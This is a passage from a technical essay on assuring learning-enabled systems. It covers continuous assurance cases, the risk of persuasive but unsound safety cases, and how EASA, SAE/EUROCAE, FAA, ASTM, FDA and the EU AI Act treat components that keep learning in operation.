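ENTRUST updates an assurance case when the system reconfigures itself, but a case may also need updating when engineers install new software or when assumptions fail without any reconfiguration. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that covers all three situations. Each claim has machine-readable tags for the monitor that checks its assumptions, the lowest acceptable confidence, and the estimated cost of producing the evidence again. The framework reopens a claim if the monitor detects a violation or confidence falls below the minimum. After an update, it sorts the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and uses cost and importance to decide which evidence to renew first.

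Abeywickrama and colleagues use the example of a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. The robot slows down if the dose passes one threshold and stops to await retrieval if it passes a higher one. They implemented only the design-time phase. When a PRISM property or result changes, their tool rewrites the corresponding part of the argument. Engineers still link results from the other model checker by hand. The researchers have designed monitoring and renewal after deployment but have not yet implemented them.

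The confidence thresholds need care because small doubts about several claims can add up. Suppose a claim depends on five others, each with a confidence of exactly 0.95, and the threshold is 0.95. None of the five reopens, but if their errors never coincide, the probability that all five are true is only 0.75.

### Persuasive cases that are wrong

Critics object that an assurance case can convince its readers without being sound. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that competent work on the case would have identified the fire risk, and that the people involved had widely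 assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

The delivery robot's case has a flaw of this kind, although the table looks complete because every row has an entry under "Evidence". The top claim is that the robot *always* stops, but 3,000 scenes without a miss show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the detector misses at most about one person in 1,000.

Automation could make this worse. The fruit-picking robot had a faulty model in which a retry could reach any fruit. It would still have verified its new setting against that model and, under ENTRUST, produced a complete assurance case that looked the same as a correct one.

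Defenders reply that an explicit argument at least gives reviewers something to challenge. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 requires engineers to record the doubts that could defeat each step and show how they resolved them. A reviewer could note beside the robot's third claim that one miss in 1,000 is not "never", an objection that has no obvious place in a checklist. The engineers would then have to weaken the claim or find better evidence.

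The reply seems right, but it works only if the reviewers are independent and have time to look for faults, which is difficult when a system generates a new case every few minutes. People can realistically review the template, the models and the assumptions, and let the software fill in the results. A person should then review any change that goes beyond the template.

### Aviation

European guidance so far covers only components that stop learning before approval. EASA's March 2024 concept paper applies to models that are "frozen" at approval and explicitly excludes online learning. EASA asks for what it calls learning assurance, which means planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and provide evidence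 that the model performs adequately on new data and stays robust in all foreseeable conditions.

The paper limits how critical the component may be. Aviation assigns software a development assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. For supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, EASA will initially accept nothing at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, it will accept only level D, partly because methods for bounding the error on new data are less mature. It also doesn't allow the assurance level to be reduced for items within the learning component. This seems to limit how far a trusted fallback can justify weaker requirements on the network.

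EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A planned second proposal would apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of the next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present. Its summary of the additions doesn't mention online learning. Reinforcement learning doesn't require online learning, since a developer can train a policy in a simulator and freeze it before approval. In a conference paper that September, EASA (2026) suggested that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage data drift and declining performance after deployment,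 which matters for frozen components too.

The industry standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, takes the same approach. It is being developed jointly by SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation. According to slides on the seventh draft (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), the first issue will cover only supervised offline learning at level C or below. The slides also list "preventing online learning" as one way to limit risk. Once deployed, the model counts as ordinary software that is either qualified or not. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) still described the standard as in development later that year.

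For air traffic management, the draft extends to software assurance level 2, the second most demanding, while EASA, according to its paper, will not initially accept learning components at that level.

The US FAA's roadmap for AI safety has the guiding principle "Differentiate Between Learned AI and Learning AI". A learned system finishes training before it enters service, whereas a learning system continues to change in service. The principle separates two assurance problems, but the roadmap does not approve or ban either kind of system.

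ASTM International, another standards body, offers a different route. Its practice F3269, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes how to bound the behavior of a complex aircraft function with runtime assurance. The safety argument relies on the monitor and the recovery function, so in principle the complex function can keep learning. An applicant still has to persuade the authority to accept the practice for a particular aircraft.

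EASA's 2024 guidance and the draft standard therefore do not cover the Cessna controller that learned in flight. Neither provides a way to verify that a learner converges in time, the largest gap on Jacklin's 2008 list, because both exclude the components that need such verification.

### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

Since December 2022, US law has allowed makers of medical devices to obtain approval for changes before making them. The maker submits what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls a predetermined change control plan. In it, the maker describes the intended changes, explains how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI software in December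 2024.

For example, a plan for software that detects eye disease might allow retraining on images from new cameras if each version still finds at least 90 per cent of cases in a separate test set. Using the software to diagnose a different disease would require a new submission. The guidance covers both automatic changes and those made by people, so the software can learn during operation, but only within the plan.

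The EU AI Act also permits high-risk systems to continue learning in use. Article 15 requires their developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address such feedback loops with suitable measures. A delivery robot could create a feedback loop by wrongly judging a street to be dangerous. It would then avoid the street and never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

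Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. This exception closely resembles the FDA's approach.

The dates on which these duties take effect depend on the outcome of a proposed amendment. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies them from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in November, would postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

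The Act applies to aircraft mostly through aviation law. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as a response to Section 2 of the Act's Chapter III, which contains the rule on feedback loops. The exception for predetermined changes is in another section, so it does not automatically apply to aviation.

### Freezing each version or approving the bounds

| Document | Status | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|
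| EASA's 2024 concept paper | Guidance | Excluded |
| SAE and EUROCAE's draft | Standard in development | Excluded |
| FAA roadmap | Principles | Distinguished from learning before deployment, but not regulated |
| ASTM F3269 | Voluntary standard | Confined by a monitor and a fallback |
| FDA change control plans | Law and guidance | Allowed within an approved plan |
| EU AI Act | Law | Allowed, with duties on feedback loops |

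These documents reflect two strategies. Developers can freeze the component and seek approval for each new version, or they can seek approval once for the bounds within which it may change.

Freezing a component means that all the evidence applies to a single version of the software. After an accident, investigators can rerun exactly what the vehicle ran. Operating experience also accumulates faster, because identical machines can pool their hours. If 100 robots with identical software each work for 1,000 hours without a collision, we can be 95 per cent confident that their collision rate is at most about 3 per 100,000 hours. If each robot has learned something different, its own record supports a limit of only about 3 per 1,000 hours.

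But a frozen component can become unsafe when its surroundings change. As the sensors aged, a gas classifier that Gheibi and Weyns trained only once did much worse than one that kept learning. Slow re-approval would leave the worse version in use, and it would come too late for an aircraft that has just lost part of a wing.

Approving bounds avoids the delay, but the bounds must limit harm. Suppose a plan lets the detection rate of the eye-disease software fall by up to one percentage point with each new version. Ten updates could lower the rate from 95 to 85 per cent. The plan should require every version to be compared with the one the regulator originally approved, and should limit the total risk of error over all the tests.

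The choice between freezing a component and letting it learn depends on what the safety evidence covers. The delivery robot's steering network can learn within bounds because a separate module checks every command and the proof holds for any weights. Its detector has no such protection, because the decision module receives no information about a person the detector misses. Until engineers add an independent sensor that would detect that person, the case for freezing the detector and testing each version before release is stronger.
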